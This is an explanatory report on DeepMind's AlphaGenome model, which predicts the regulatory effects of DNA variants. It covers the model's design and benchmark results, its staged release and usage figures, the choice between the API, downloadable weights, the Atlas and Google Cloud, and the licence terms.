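# How scientists gained access to AlphaGenome and what they have done with it

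## What AlphaGenome predicts about a change in DNA

AlphaGenome is an artificial intelligence model from Google DeepMind that predicts how a change in DNA alters gene activity. DeepMind announced it on June 25, 2025, and *Nature* published the paper describing it on January 28, 2026. Given a stretch of DNA sequence, the model estimates what laboratory instruments would measure along it in hundreds of human and mouse tissues and cell types, such as how much RNA the cells make or which proteins attach to the DNA. Researchers compare its predictions for a normal sequence and a mutated one to get a first guess at what the mutation does. In September 2026, DeepMind added AlphaGenome Atlas, a database of precomputed predictions. Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues announced a successor model on November 11, 2026, in *AlphaGenome 2*.

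### Genes and the DNA that controls them

DNA is a chain built from four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, and the human genome is about three billion letters long. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA. For most of the genes that interest AlphaGenome's users, the cell then uses the RNA as a recipe for a protein. About 2% of the genome codes for proteins. The other 98% is non-coding DNA, part of which controls when and where genes are active. This control is how a liver cell and a nerve cell can carry the same DNA but do different work.

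Geneticists compare a person's DNA with a standard reference sequence and call any difference a variant. A single-nucleotide variant swaps one letter for another; other variants insert or delete letters. A variant in coding DNA may change a protein directly, and DeepMind has a separate model, AlphaMissense, for those. A variant in non-coding DNA usually doesn't change the protein itself, but it can change how much of the protein cells make, or which tissues make it.

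Gene expression is the amount of RNA a cell makes from a gene. Before using that RNA, the cell cuts it at set points, discards some pieces and rejoins the rest, a process called splicing. A variant near a cutting point can make the cell leave out a piece that belongs in the final RNA or keep one it should have discarded, and the protein is then faulty or isn't made at all. Avsec and Latysheva (2025) noted in *AlphaGenome*, which introduced the model, that splicing errors can cause some forms of cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that clogs the lungs with thick mucus.

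Whether a gene is active also depends on whether the cell's machinery can reach it. DNA winds around proteins called histones, tightly in some places and loosely in others, and biologists call the loose parts accessible. There, proteins called transcription factors can attach to particular short patterns of letters and turn genes up or down. Some of these sites are right beside the gene they control. Others, called enhancers, are far along the DNA, which folds to bring them close to the gene. In 465 of the 471 enhancer–gene pairs that experiments had confirmed, the enhancer lies within a million letters of its gene, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, the *Nature* paper on the model by Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026).

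### Why laboratories wanted predictions

Most of the variants that geneticists have linked to human traits and diseases lie in non-coding DNA. Geneticists can know that a variant is associated with a disease and still know little about which gene it affects, in which cells, or whether it turns the gene up or down. Laboratories can test these effects one variant at a time, but each of the three billion letters of the human genome could change into any of three others, which makes about 9 billion possible single-letter changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), the announcement of the database, describes testing them all in the laboratory as practically impossible.

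The existing methods also have gaps that more money would not entirely close, which Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*. One approach compares many people to find variants associated with higher or lower expression of a gene. But people inherit neighbouring variants together, so the comparison often cannot separate the variant that affects expression from its neighbours. It also has little power to detect the effects of rare variants and depends on obtaining tissue, which is easy for blood but not for a living brain. A second approach, the massively parallel reporter assay, tests thousands of short DNA fragments at once, but outside their natural place in the genome. Editing the DNA inside living cells avoids that problem, but researchers can do it only at a limited number of sites and in cell types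 that tolerate the procedure.

A prediction from sequence alone doesn't have these particular limits. It can be made for a variant that only one person in the world carries, and for tissues nobody can biopsy, as long as the model has learned something about them. Its most obvious use is to narrow thousands of candidate variants down to a few worth an experiment. Predictions used this way can be wrong fairly often and still save months of work.

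### A million letters in, thousands of tracks out

AlphaGenome accepts up to about 1 million letters of DNA and a label for the species. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation*, a study of a blood-group gene, had to fit its sequences to one of five lengths, from about 2,000 letters to the full million.

The model predicts 5,930 tracks for a human sequence and 1,128 for a mouse sequence. A track is one kind of laboratory measurement in one tissue or cell type, given as values along the DNA, such as the amount of RNA in the colon or the accessibility of DNA in a liver cancer cell line. *AlphaGenome*, the June 2025 preprint by Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, gives the number of tracks for each type of measurement. The table groups these types by what they describe.

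| What the tracks describe | Human tracks | Mouse tracks | One value for every |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA made from genes | 667 | 173 | letter |
| Where the copying into RNA starts | 558 | 188 | letter |
| Splicing (cutting points, how often cells use them, which ends join) | 1,472 | 364 | letter |
| DNA accessibility | 472 | 85 | letter |
| Chemical marks on histones | 1,116 | 183 | 128 letters |
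| Binding of transcription factors | 1,617 | 127 | 128 letters |
| Contacts between distant stretches of DNA | 28 | 8 | 2,048 letters |

More than a quarter of the 5,930 human tracks describe transcription factors, and a tissue can have many tracks for one measurement and none for another, so the number of tracks is not the number of tissues covered.

A deletion in a gene called DLG1 shows why it helps to predict several kinds of track. The deletion removes four letters of DNA, and in artery tissue from a donor who carries it, the RNA lacks a whole segment. AlphaGenome's predictions all agreed with this. It predicted that the segment's cutting point would be used less, the joins on either side of the segment would disappear, a new join would skip over it, and the RNA from the segment itself would drop away. Earlier splicing models would have covered only part of this. The developers picked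 the example, so it illustrates the output but is little evidence of how often the output is right.

### How the model works

AlphaGenome starts with convolutional layers, which slide small filters, the first 15 letters wide, along the sequence to pick up short patterns. These layers also merge neighbouring positions, halving the length seven times and reducing a million letters to 8,192 positions that each summarise 128 letters. Nine transformer blocks, the same basic design that underlies large language models, then pass information between all of these positions. This step allows an enhancer to influence the prediction for a distant gene, although the developers say control regions more than 100,000 letters away remain hard to capture. The final layers expand the summary back to single letters, using detail saved from the earlier convolutional layers, and convert it into tracks. The model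 has about 450 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

Much of this design comes from Enformer, DeepMind's previous model of gene regulation, from 2021. Enformer could take in about 200,000 letters of DNA, but it gave its predictions in blocks of 128 letters. Borzoi, a later model from another group, took in about 500,000 letters and used blocks of 32, which are still too coarse for splicing, where the exact letter matters. Specialist models such as SpliceAI made predictions letter by letter, but they took in 10,000 letters or fewer, so they could miss distant enhancers.

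AlphaGenome's main technical advance is to combine long input with fine output. DeepMind did this by splitting each million-letter sequence across eight of its own processors during training. When the team trained versions with coarser output, the models got worse at predicting splicing and accessibility, which depend on fine detail. Their predictions of histone marks and DNA contacts hardly changed. Avsec and Latysheva say that training a single model took only four hours and half the computing used for the original Enformer, not counting the distillation step described below.

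All the training data came from public projects. ENCODE, a long-running catalogue of the working parts of the genome, supplied measurements of RNA, DNA accessibility, histone marks and transcription factors. GTEx, which collects tissue from donors, supplied more RNA data. FANTOM5 contributed maps of where genes start, and the 4D Nucleome project contributed maps of how DNA folds. For the RNA data, the team used only samples of untreated, unmodified cells, then averaged across experiments and donors. An RNA track therefore describes a typical untreated tissue and doesn't show, for example, how that tissue responds to a drug.

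This training set contains an enormous number of measurements but very little variety of DNA. According to the abstract of a talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, it has two independent training examples, the reference human genome and the reference mouse genome. AlphaGenome learned which patterns of letters go with which measurements at different places in the genome. Its training included no experiments that changed a letter and recorded the result, so when it predicts the effect of a variant, it applies what it learned to a sequence that no experiment in the training set covered.

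DeepMind added a second stage of training, called distillation, partly to make that step more reliable. It trained several "teacher" models on the experimental data, then trained a single "student" to reproduce their combined predictions on sequences with random mutations. Without the mutations, the student was worse at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers gene expression. The student is the version that scores variants, and it takes less than a second per variant on a high-end Nvidia H100 chip.

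To score a variant, the user's software uses AlphaGenome to predict the tracks for both the reference sequence and the sequence with the change, then compares the two predictions. The variant score summarizes the difference using a formula that depends on the type of track. It measures the size of a molecular effect, not whether the variant causes disease.

AlphaGenome predicts a fixed set of tracks, based mainly on bulk samples, in which many kinds of cell are mixed together. A researcher whose cell type is missing has to use the nearest available one. To address this limit, its successor, AlphaGenome 2, takes the same million letters of DNA but also takes a description of the tissue, cell type or cell state of interest. Gayoso and colleagues trained it on measurements from single cells as well as bulk tissue. They report that, when 90% of its picks have to be correct, it finds twice as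 many of the variants that alter expression in particular cell types.

### What the developers' tests found

In 24 of DeepMind's tests, AlphaGenome had to predict tracks for parts of the genome left out of its training, and it beat the best outside model in 22. Another 26 tests covered the effects of variants. AlphaGenome matched or beat the best outside model in 24 of these according to the June 2025 preprint, and in 25 according to the *Nature* paper. These results are more impressive because DeepMind compared it with the strongest model it could find for each task, such as Borzoi for gene expression and the specialized model Pangolin for most of the splicing tests. However, DeepMind also chose which tests to include, and the counts do not show the margins.

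In the gene expression test, the model predicts whether a variant raises or lowers the expression of a particular gene. GTEx has both DNA and RNA from its donors, so geneticists can identify variants that very probably raise or lower expression. The score is the probability that the model correctly ranks a pair of variants, one that raises expression and one that lowers it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Averaged over tissues, Borzoi scored 0.75 and AlphaGenome 0.80.

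A difference of five hundredths matters to a laboratory that wants to act only on confident predictions. If the laboratory sets a cut-off so that 90% of the predictions it keeps are correct, 19% of the GTEx variants pass with Borzoi and 41% with AlphaGenome. AlphaGenome's scores for the other 59% are too weak to rely on at that standard.

The model predicts the direction of an effect much better than its size. Across 17,675 variants, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.50, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly. When only the sizes of the effects are compared, ignoring plus and minus signs, the correlation drops to 0.10. Large scores are more reliable, and among variants that scored higher than 99% of common variants, the correlation was 0.73. A user should probably take a large score seriously but give little weight to the difference between two small ones.

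It is harder still to pick out the responsible variant from others at a similar distance from the gene, which is often what a geneticist most wants to do. AlphaGenome's own scores did about as well as Borzoi's on this task. AlphaGenome did better only after the team trained a second, simpler model on its scores from several kinds of track, which raised the result from 0.68 to 0.75 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The best previous method scored 0.71.

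Across the 17 variant tests that the preprint charts, AlphaGenome's median improvement over the best competitor is 8.8%, with results ranging from a 5.7% loss to a 59.1% gain. Both papers report a 25.5% gain for predicting the direction of expression changes, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 0.75 to 0.80. The figure fits the improvement on a related measure, the correlation between predicted and measured effects, which rose from 0.39 to 0.49.

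AlphaGenome and competing models scored similarly on splicing. On variants from ClinVar, a public database of variants and their links to disease, AlphaGenome led in all three categories by about 0.02 on a scale that ends at 1. On MFASS, an experiment in which researchers put rare variants into small artificial genes and measured the splicing directly, it scored 0.51 and Pangolin scored 0.54. A laboratory that cares only about splicing would gain little accuracy by switching from Pangolin, though it would learn more about what the variant does to the RNA.

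Avsec and colleagues also tested the model on the kind of problem laboratories wanted it for. They took 18,537 groups of variants from studies of diseases and traits, each containing variants that might explain one signal in the genome. Using a cut-off that had given 80% accuracy on the GTEx variants, AlphaGenome confidently predicted the direction of effect for at least one variant in 49% of the groups. But that variant may not be the one causing the signal, and when the team weighted each variant by the probability that it is the cause, the share fell to 11%. A standard statistical method had left many of those groups unresolved, so the two approaches work best together.

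## How the model was released and how many scientists have used it

DeepMind released AlphaGenome in stages over about 17 months. It began with a free online service for academic researchers, then added downloads, a commercial version and a website that people can use without programming. The published usage figures cover only the first online service.

| Date | What opened | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
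| June 25, 2025 | Preview of the online service | Non-commercial researchers |
| January 28, 2026 | Code, weights and most of the training data, with the *Nature* paper | Anyone for the code, non-commercial researchers for the weights |
| July 6, 2026 | AlphaGenome on Google Cloud | Paying customers, on request |
| September 8, 2026 | AlphaGenome Atlas | Non-commercial researchers |
| November 11, 2026 | AlphaGenome 2, through the online service | Non-commercial researchers |
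| November 17, 2026 | AlphaGenome on Google Cloud without an access request | Any paying customer |

### From an online preview to a public download

The online service is an API, which lets a user's program send requests to a model running on Google's computers. Researchers could get predictions this way, but they couldn't inspect the model's internals or train it further on their own data. When Avsec and colleagues announced the preview, they promised to release the model itself later but gave no date.

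That took seven months. On the day the *Nature* paper came out, DeepMind released the model's weights, or parameters, which a laboratory needs to run or adapt the model on its own computers. Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, gives them immediately to anyone who logs in and accepts the non-commercial terms. DeepMind also published the data it had used to train and test the model, except for the GTEx tissue measurements, which it couldn't share for licensing reasons.

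The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026) is true of the code, which has a standard open-source licence, but not of the weights. The January release drew enough attention that some later coverage, such as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s AlphaGenome Atlas maps all 9 billion possible human DNA changes* (2026), treats it as the model's launch, although researchers had already been using the API for seven months.

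Companies had to wait longer. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced on July 6 that customers could deploy AlphaGenome on the platform. They pay a licence fee, according to Google Cloud's documentation, and also pay for the machines the model runs on. Until November 17, customers also had to ask Google for access, even though Google DeepMind had described the model in September as already available for commercial use.

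The Atlas opened on September 8 through a website, the existing API and an add-on for Antigravity, Google's software for working with AI agents. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI for science team, told reporters that researchers could now reach a comprehensive map of human genetic variation "by simply opening a browser" (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*). Commercial access to the Atlas was to follow "soon". Kohli said even Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, would need a commercial licence.

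DeepMind has so far released AlphaGenome 2 in the same order as before, opening the API first. In mid-November 2026, Toolome, a directory of AI tools for biology, listed the weights as unreleased, and companies could use the model only through a private preview or Google Cloud. Laboratories that want to run AlphaGenome on their own machines therefore still have to use the version from January.

### A million calls a day, or a million in all?

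DeepMind published its first usage figures with the January release. Blockchain News' *AlphaGenome API by Google DeepMind Achieves 1 Million Daily Calls* (2026) relayed a company post saying that the API had more than 3,000 users in 160 countries and received over 1 million calls (requests to the model) a day. SiliconANGLE attributed the same daily figure to DeepMind on the same date.

Other accounts from that week differ. Newswav's *Google unveils AI that can predict how DNA mutations cause disease* reports Kohli as saying that about 3,000 scientists had made one million calls since June 2025, which would make one million the total for the whole period. A day after DeepMind's post, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, celebrated over 1 million calls from 160 countries but did not say what period this covered, according to Blockchain News' *AlphaGenome API Surpasses 1 Million Calls* (2026).

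The two readings imply very different rates of use. A million calls a day would be about 333 per user per day. A million calls in total would be about 333 per user over seven months, or one or two per user per day, and about 4,600 a day across all users.

The daily figure is very probably right. It appears in DeepMind's own post, and Pichai's wording is compatible with it, since a service that handles over a million calls a day has also handled over a million in total. Only the Newswav report clearly gives the number as a total, and the accidental omission of "a day" could explain that.

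How researchers use the model supports the same conclusion. According to Agentpedia's guide to the Atlas, Google intends the API for analyses that need thousands of predictions, but not for jobs with more than a million. Assuming one call per prediction, a hundred projects with 10,000 predictions each would make a million calls. If 3,000 scientists had made only that many in total over seven months, most of them would have done little more than try the model out.

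Google could also easily handle a million calls a day. That is about 12 a second, which a dozen or so H100 chips running continuously could serve if every call were for a single variant. Some calls will need more computation, but a load of this order is still manageable for a company of Google's size.

The daily figure is for late January 2026 and can't be turned into a total. Multiplying it by the 217 days since the preview opened would give 217 million calls, which is almost certainly too high, because the API started with no users and gained them over time. DeepMind may also have picked a busy period to report.

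### Nine thousand users by September

When the Atlas came out, DeepMind told *Nature* that about 9,000 researchers had used the API since its release, three times the January figure. If both numbers count everyone who had ever used the API, about 14 people a day joined in the first seven months and about 27 a day in the next seven. Sign-ups therefore sped up after January, even though researchers with their own hardware no longer needed the API.

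AlphaGenome's nine thousand users are still few compared with the millions who have used the public database of AlphaFold, DeepMind's model of protein structure. SiliconANGLE attributes the difference to AlphaGenome's API, which requires some programming. Agentpedia reports that DeepMind's product team made the same argument for building the Atlas, saying that many biologists and clinical researchers don't write code.

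This is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison isn't fair. Anyone who looks up a single protein on the AlphaFold website counts as a user, while a user of the AlphaGenome API has at least written or copied a short program. Far more biologists also have reason to look up a protein than to interpret a change in non-coding DNA. The number of people who visit the Atlas in its first year would be a better test, because the Atlas requires no programming but covers the same specialised subject.

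The Atlas also provides scores that would be impractical to compute through the API. At a million calls a day and one variant per call, scoring every variant in the Atlas would take about 25 years.

The reports of the 9,000 figure don't give a new number of calls, so it's unclear whether the typical user became more or less active after January. Google DeepMind's own announcement of the Atlas gives no user count and describes the model only as having "found widespread use in research".

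### Who counts as a user

Sources describe the January figure differently. DeepMind's post referred to "users", SiliconANGLE wrote that more than 3,000 scientists had "adopted" the API, and Citizen Digital's *Google unveils AI tool probing mysteries of human genome* reported that the model had been "tested by" 3,000 scientists. These terms could describe very different groups. A student who ran the tutorial once and a laboratory that submits variants every day may each count as one user, and neither the January nor the September figure separates registered users from those who were still active.

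The median user probably makes far fewer calls than the average of 333 a day, because usage of research software is often lopsided. Programs make the calls, and a single program can make thousands in an afternoon. If, hypothetically, 30 of the 3,000 users made 90% of the calls, those 30 would average 30,000 calls a day each and everyone else about 34.

The number of countries is even weaker evidence. Three thousand users in 160 countries is an average of about 19 per country, and a single user is enough to put a country on the list. The number shows that access is broad, but not that laboratories in Africa or South America, for example, rely on the model.

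On the other hand, the API figures leave out several groups entirely:

- People who downloaded the weights run the model on their own machines, and their predictions never pass through the API.
- Companies on Google Cloud run their own copy.
- Visitors to the Atlas website look up stored predictions and don't run the model.
- Some researchers may soon see AlphaGenome's results inside other software. Ewan Birney, director of the European Bioinformatics Institute, told Kahn that his organisation is working to add the Atlas's summary score to the Variant Effect Predictor, a widely used tool for annotating variants.

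The number of people who have used AlphaGenome's predictions in some form is therefore probably higher than the API count, but these figures are not enough to work out how much higher. Adding up separate counts for each route would not give the total either, because some people will have used two or three of them.

Future API counts will be harder to interpret than the two published so far. The same API has also served the Atlas since September and AlphaGenome 2 since November. A single total could now include both people who only look up stored scores and people who run the original model on new sequences. AI agents working through Antigravity can also send requests, so the number of calls is a less reliable guide to the number of interested scientists. The 9,000 figure dates from the day the Atlas opened, so it is probably the last count that covers AlphaGenome alone.

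### What they were working on

Kohli said scientists were using AlphaGenome to study cancer and neurodegenerative disease, among other subjects. He is an executive describing his own company's users, and his list of subjects doesn't show how many of the 3,000 scientists studied each one or how many got useful results.

DeepMind's June 2025 announcement of AlphaGenome included a leukaemia example, in which Avsec and colleagues used the model to reproduce a disease mechanism that other researchers had already found. This was the developers' own analysis of known mutations, so it isn't evidence of outside use.

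The outside scientists whom DeepMind names are easier to check, but many are not independent. Caleb Lareau of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center praised AlphaGenome in the June 2025 announcement, and Google DeepMind lists him among the contributors to the Atlas. The same list includes the researchers from the Broad Institute, the University of Exeter and the Stowers Institute whose early results DeepMind presented at the Atlas launch. These scientists applied the model to real research problems, and some of their predictions held up in the laboratory. But they worked with the developers and had access before everyone else, so their experience may not be typical.

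Published papers are a better guide to independent use, if one checks how they used the model. A raw citation count would combine papers that used AlphaGenome with papers that present competing models or only mention it in an introduction. It would also have to include citations of both the 2025 preprint and the *Nature* paper without counting the same article twice. A study that reports AlphaGenome predictions in its methods and then tests them, as the work on the RHD blood-group gene did, is much stronger evidence that the model contributes to research than another thousand registered users would be.

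## Choosing between the API, the weights, the Atlas and Google Cloud

Most academic users should start with the Atlas or the API, because both are free and neither needs special hardware. The weights are worth the extra work for people who need millions of new predictions, want to train the model further or can't send their data to Google. Google Cloud is mainly for companies, which can't use the free versions.

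Switching after a wrong first choice takes little work, because the API, the downloaded model and the Google Cloud version share most of their Python functions. Moving a script from one to another mainly means changing the lines that load the model. A laboratory can try an idea on a few dozen variants through the API and switch to its own machines later.

### How many predictions the job needs

The API suits jobs that need thousands of predictions, but probably not jobs that need more than a million, according to *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome*, the front page of Google DeepMind's documentation. The service limits queries at a rate that varies with demand, so users can't know in advance how long a large job will take.

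*GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models*, a comparison of DNA models, includes AlphaGenome in only one of its tasks because the API's rules prohibited evaluations of more than a million variants. The team ran its tests before DeepMind released the weights. Anyone repeating the comparison now could run all the tasks on their own hardware.

Setting up the API is simple. The user gets a key, which works like a password, and installs a Python package with `pip install -U alphagenome`. A beginner can leave the installation to Google DeepMind's *Quick start*, a notebook for Google Colab, which runs Python in a web browser. One line of code then connects to the model. Google DeepMind's *Installation* recommends storing the key in Colab's "Secrets" panel under the name `ALPHA_GENOME_API_KEY`.

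The commands in the installation guide's "Running locally" section install the `alphagenome` package on the user's computer, but the model still runs on Google's servers. Running the model locally requires the weights and a second package, `alphagenome_research`.

A job that involves only single-letter changes to human DNA may not need the model, because the Atlas already contains the predictions. Zitnik Lab's *Alphagenome Tools*, a Harvard group's guide to using the model through its own software, describes Atlas lookups as fast and suited to a high rate of queries, and directs users to the live model for insertions and deletions. Mouse DNA, artificial sequences and combinations of variants also need the live model, because the Atlas covers each human single-letter change separately.

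One person's genome typically differs from the reference at four to five million places. Sending 4.5 million variants to the API would far exceed the recommended maximum and equal about four days of the entire service's traffic in January 2026. On a laboratory's own H100 chip, each variant needs two predictions of about 0.2 seconds each, so the whole set would take about 23 days.

Most of that work is unnecessary, because well over 80% of the differences are single-letter changes, which the user can look up in the Atlas. The remaining 600,000 or so, mostly short insertions and deletions, would take about three days on one H100. A geneticist looking for the cause of a rare disease can also discard variants that are common in the population, which usually removes more than 95% of the list. That might leave 5,000 to 25,000 insertions and deletions, few enough to score through the API.

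The result is still a list of separate scores. Google DeepMind has not designed or validated AlphaGenome to predict the combined effect of all the variants in a person's genome. Adding up the scores would not reliably show how that person's genes behave.

Studies of whole populations need far more computing. Argonne National Laboratory's *High-Throughput Genomic Variant Effect Prediction Using AlphaGenome on H100 GPU Infrastructure* describes a plan to score about a billion variants in weeks. At full input length, one H100 would need almost 14 years, so finishing in eight weeks would require about 90 chips. Shortening the input from a million letters to about 131,000 makes each prediction roughly seven times as fast, but leaves out more distant enhancers.

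### Whether the model must be adapted

Fine-tuning (further training on new data) lets a laboratory add a cell type or a kind of experiment that AlphaGenome's tracks don't cover. It requires the weights, because the API only returns predictions and Google Cloud doesn't support fine-tuning on the version it sells. Companies therefore have no published way to adapt the model.

A laboratory that fine-tunes AlphaGenome usually keeps the main body of the model, which converts DNA into a numerical summary, and adds new final layers that predict the new measurement. *Finetuning*, the guide to a community version of the model called alphagenome-pytorch, describes several ways to train it. The fastest trains only the new layers. LoRA also trains small additions to the main body, and full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter.

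DeepMind's original code is awkward to modify for this purpose, according to *Fine-tuning AlphaGenome in native JAX/Haiku*, a February 2026 post by Alan Murphy, Masayuki Nagai and colleagues. Their package, alphagenome-ft, adds these options without changing DeepMind's code.

*Adapting AlphaGenome to MPRA data*, a companion post, describes fine-tuning the model on data from massively parallel reporter assays and from STARR-seq, a related method that also tests short fragments of DNA. Running the full model on these fragments wastes computation because the software has to pad each one to fit a much longer input. The developers kept only the encoder, the early layers that detect short patterns, and trained it to predict the assay results. It achieved state-of-the-art accuracy on both kinds of data and ran about 500 times as fast as the full model.

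That speed is most useful to researchers who design DNA and need to compare huge numbers of candidate sequences. The shortcut works because isolated fragments have no distant enhancers to consider, so it would be a poor choice for a variant whose effect depends on them. The encoder's training seems to carry over to other species. *AlphaGenome Encoder*, the download page for the fine-tuned versions, includes some for fruit flies, tobacco and maize, although AlphaGenome was trained only on human and mouse DNA.

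Fine-tuning doesn't always help this much. *BEND 2.0* (2026) trained a simple model on AlphaGenome's internal summary of the DNA to predict how mutations affect splicing. On genes left out of that training, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.650, compared with 0.621 for AlphaGenome's ordinary predictions. A laboratory should run the unmodified model first, because it may already be good enough.

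AlphaGenome 2 may remove the need for fine-tuning when a cell type is missing. Gayoso and colleagues designed it to work out a cell's state from RNA measurements that the user supplies. Each request can include data from up to 256 cells. The model had a twofold lead over a version of AlphaGenome fine-tuned on single-cell data in finding variants that alter gene expression. Gayoso and colleagues plan to release its weights after their paper is formally published.

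### Whether the data can leave the institution

Every API request sends DNA information to Google, either the position and letters of a variant or the sequence itself. This hardly matters for variants from a public database, but is more of a concern for a patient's variants, because a few dozen can be enough to identify the person even without a name. Looking variants up in the Atlas also reveals them to Google, and a request to AlphaGenome 2 may include RNA data from a patient's cells.

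Sending a few candidate variants reveals much less than sending a whole genome, but a hospital's rules or a patient's consent form may forbid even that. With the weights, a laboratory can keep all the data on its own machines.

Google Cloud falls between the API and the weights. The customer runs a separate copy of the model in its own account and controls who can use it, but the computers still belong to Google. That may be acceptable to an organisation that already stores its genetic data there.

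### What it takes to run the weights

Researchers can download the weights from Hugging Face or Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science. DeepMind's code uses JAX, Google's software library for machine learning. Many laboratories are more familiar with PyTorch, another machine learning library, so Danila Bredikhin and colleagues made a PyTorch version.

*Porting AlphaGenome to PyTorch* describes a test in which the DNA letters around one known mutation were changed, and the PyTorch version's results closely agreed with the original model's. This is encouraging, but a laboratory should still compare the two versions on a few of its own variants before starting a large project.

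When the weights came out, SiliconANGLE reported that the model could run on a single H100. A cheaper card with 48 gigabytes (GB) of graphics memory also works, because a prediction for a million letters needs about 35 to 41 GB, but cards in that class take four to six times as long as an H100. A 24 GB card may handle only half the sequence or less.

The same 48 GB cards are enough to fine-tune the final layers alone. Full fine-tuning on million-letter sequences takes about 76 to 89 GB of memory, so it needs an H200 (141 GB) or an 80 GB H100 running the JAX version with almost no memory to spare. Laboratories with smaller cards can still fine-tune the whole model on shorter sequences.

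The download includes five versions of the model. The all-folds version learned from all the parts of the genome that DeepMind used for training, and it is the normal choice for scoring variants. For each of the four single-fold versions, DeepMind left a different part of the genome out of training.

The single-fold versions are for testing how well the model predicts tracks for DNA it wasn't trained on. If a researcher tested the all-folds version's predictions of DNA accessibility around a particular gene, it might do well partly because its training data included the measurements for that gene. Avsec and colleagues therefore used single-fold versions for their own tests on tracks.

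*SeqMaestro* (2026), a study of how DNA sequence controls gene activity in different tissues, took the same precaution. For each stretch of DNA, it used a version of AlphaGenome that hadn't been trained on that stretch. People who fine-tune the model need to be equally careful, because if they start from the all-folds version, the DNA they set aside for testing may have been in the model's original training data.

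Some universities provide the hardware and handle most of the installation. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), part of the University of Texas at Austin, offers AlphaGenome on two supercomputers, Vista and Stampede3. It supplies the code, the software it depends on, the reference genome files and an example script that scores a variant (TACC, 2026). Users have to download the weights themselves, because DeepMind's terms don't allow the centre to distribute them.

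Users at TACC still need to write or edit a short Python script, which they can run interactively or submit to a queue. The example script stops if it can't find a graphics processor, since an ordinary processor would be 10 to 100 times slower. The sample job requests one chip for an hour. An H100 can score roughly 8,000 variants in that time using the full million letters.

### What Google Cloud provides and costs

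On Google Cloud, customers choose a machine, deploy AlphaGenome on it and send it requests from Python or another program. Google supports machines with one to eight Nvidia A100 or H100 chips, each with 80 GB of memory. The smallest options are `a2-ultragpu-1g`, with one A100, and `a3-highgpu-1g`, with one H100. Customers can set the service to add machines automatically when demand rises, but they first need a large enough quota, which is Google's limit on how many chips an account may use.

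Google Cloud doesn't publish the licence fee and refers customers to its sales staff, but other companies estimate the hardware cost. CloudOptimo, which runs a price calculator, lists the smallest H100 machine at $8,076 a month. Spheron, a competing cloud provider, estimates $11.27 an hour for an H100, including a management fee of $1.47, or about $8,200 a month. Its estimate for an A100 is much lower, at $3.37 an hour, but that is for the 40 GB version, which Google doesn't support for AlphaGenome.

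The bill depends heavily on whether the customer shuts the machine down after use. Scoring 10,000 variants would take a little over an hour on one H100 and cost about $14 in hardware. Leaving it running for the rest of the month would cost thousands of dollars. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform pricing* includes a rule that customers pay for a deployed model even if they request no predictions. The rule appears in a passage about a different type of model but very probably applies here too, since the customer is renting the whole machine.

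A university that lacks only hardware has less reason to pay the licence fee, because it can run the free weights on a shared supercomputer or rent an ordinary cloud machine with a suitable chip.

### Whether the user can write code

For someone who doesn't program, the Atlas website is the obvious place to look up a few single-letter variants. JBrowse, a program for viewing genomes, is an alternative for insertions and deletions. Its experimental AlphaGenome plugin has a panel for requesting predictions and a right-click option for scoring a variant. JBrowse's tutorial, *AlphaGenome predictions*, uses stored results for an insertion that creates an enhancer near the cancer gene TAL1, so readers can try it without an API key.

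People who can't program but need something more flexible can copy DeepMind's Colab notebook and replace the example variant with their own. This works for a few variants, but a project with thousands needs someone who can write a script and check its results.

The table matches common jobs to the simplest suitable option.

| Job | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Look up a few single-letter human variants without programming | Atlas website |
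| Score the single-letter variants in one person's genome | Atlas, through the API |
| Score up to several thousand insertions or deletions | AlphaGenome through the API |
| Make predictions for a cell type measured in the user's own laboratory | AlphaGenome 2 through the API |
| Score millions of insertions or deletions | All-folds weights on a laboratory's or university's hardware |
| Score patients' variants that can't leave the institution | All-folds weights on the institution's hardware |
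| Test track predictions on DNA the model hasn't seen | Single-fold weights |
| Fine-tune AlphaGenome for academic research | Weights, with alphagenome-ft or the PyTorch version |
| Use AlphaGenome in a company | Google Cloud |

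## Who may use AlphaGenome, and for what

Universities, non-profit institutes, government bodies and private individuals may use AlphaGenome free for non-commercial work. Companies generally need a paid licence, although reporters can use the free versions even if they work for a commercial newspaper. Nobody may use the free versions to diagnose patients. Most academic projects fit within these rules, but Google's terms don't make clear whether researchers may use the free versions for industry-funded work or train new models on AlphaGenome's predictions.

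### The code, the API and the weights have different terms

Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome's Python code under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change or sell the software if they keep the copyright and licence notices. A company can therefore copy AlphaGenome's design and train its own version from scratch on public data. DeepMind describes the release as inference code, or code for running a finished model, so the company would have to build much of the training procedure itself.

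Google restricts the parts of AlphaGenome that are harder to replace. The API terms, Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), date from June 25, 2025, and apply to predictions from the online service. The model terms, Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025), date from December 10, 2025, and apply to the downloaded weights and predictions made with them. Both documents call these predictions "output". A third document, the AlphaGenome Output Terms of Use, applies to output that researchers publish or pass on.

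Google DeepMind seems to treat the later Atlas and AlphaGenome 2 much like the original API. Its *FAQs*, which cover both, limit API output and Atlas scores to non-commercial research and rule out clinical decisions. Toolome lists similar conditions for AlphaGenome 2, whose Python package also has the Apache licence. The FAQs are stricter than the June 2025 API terms about training other models, so anyone planning to do that would need to check the current terms.

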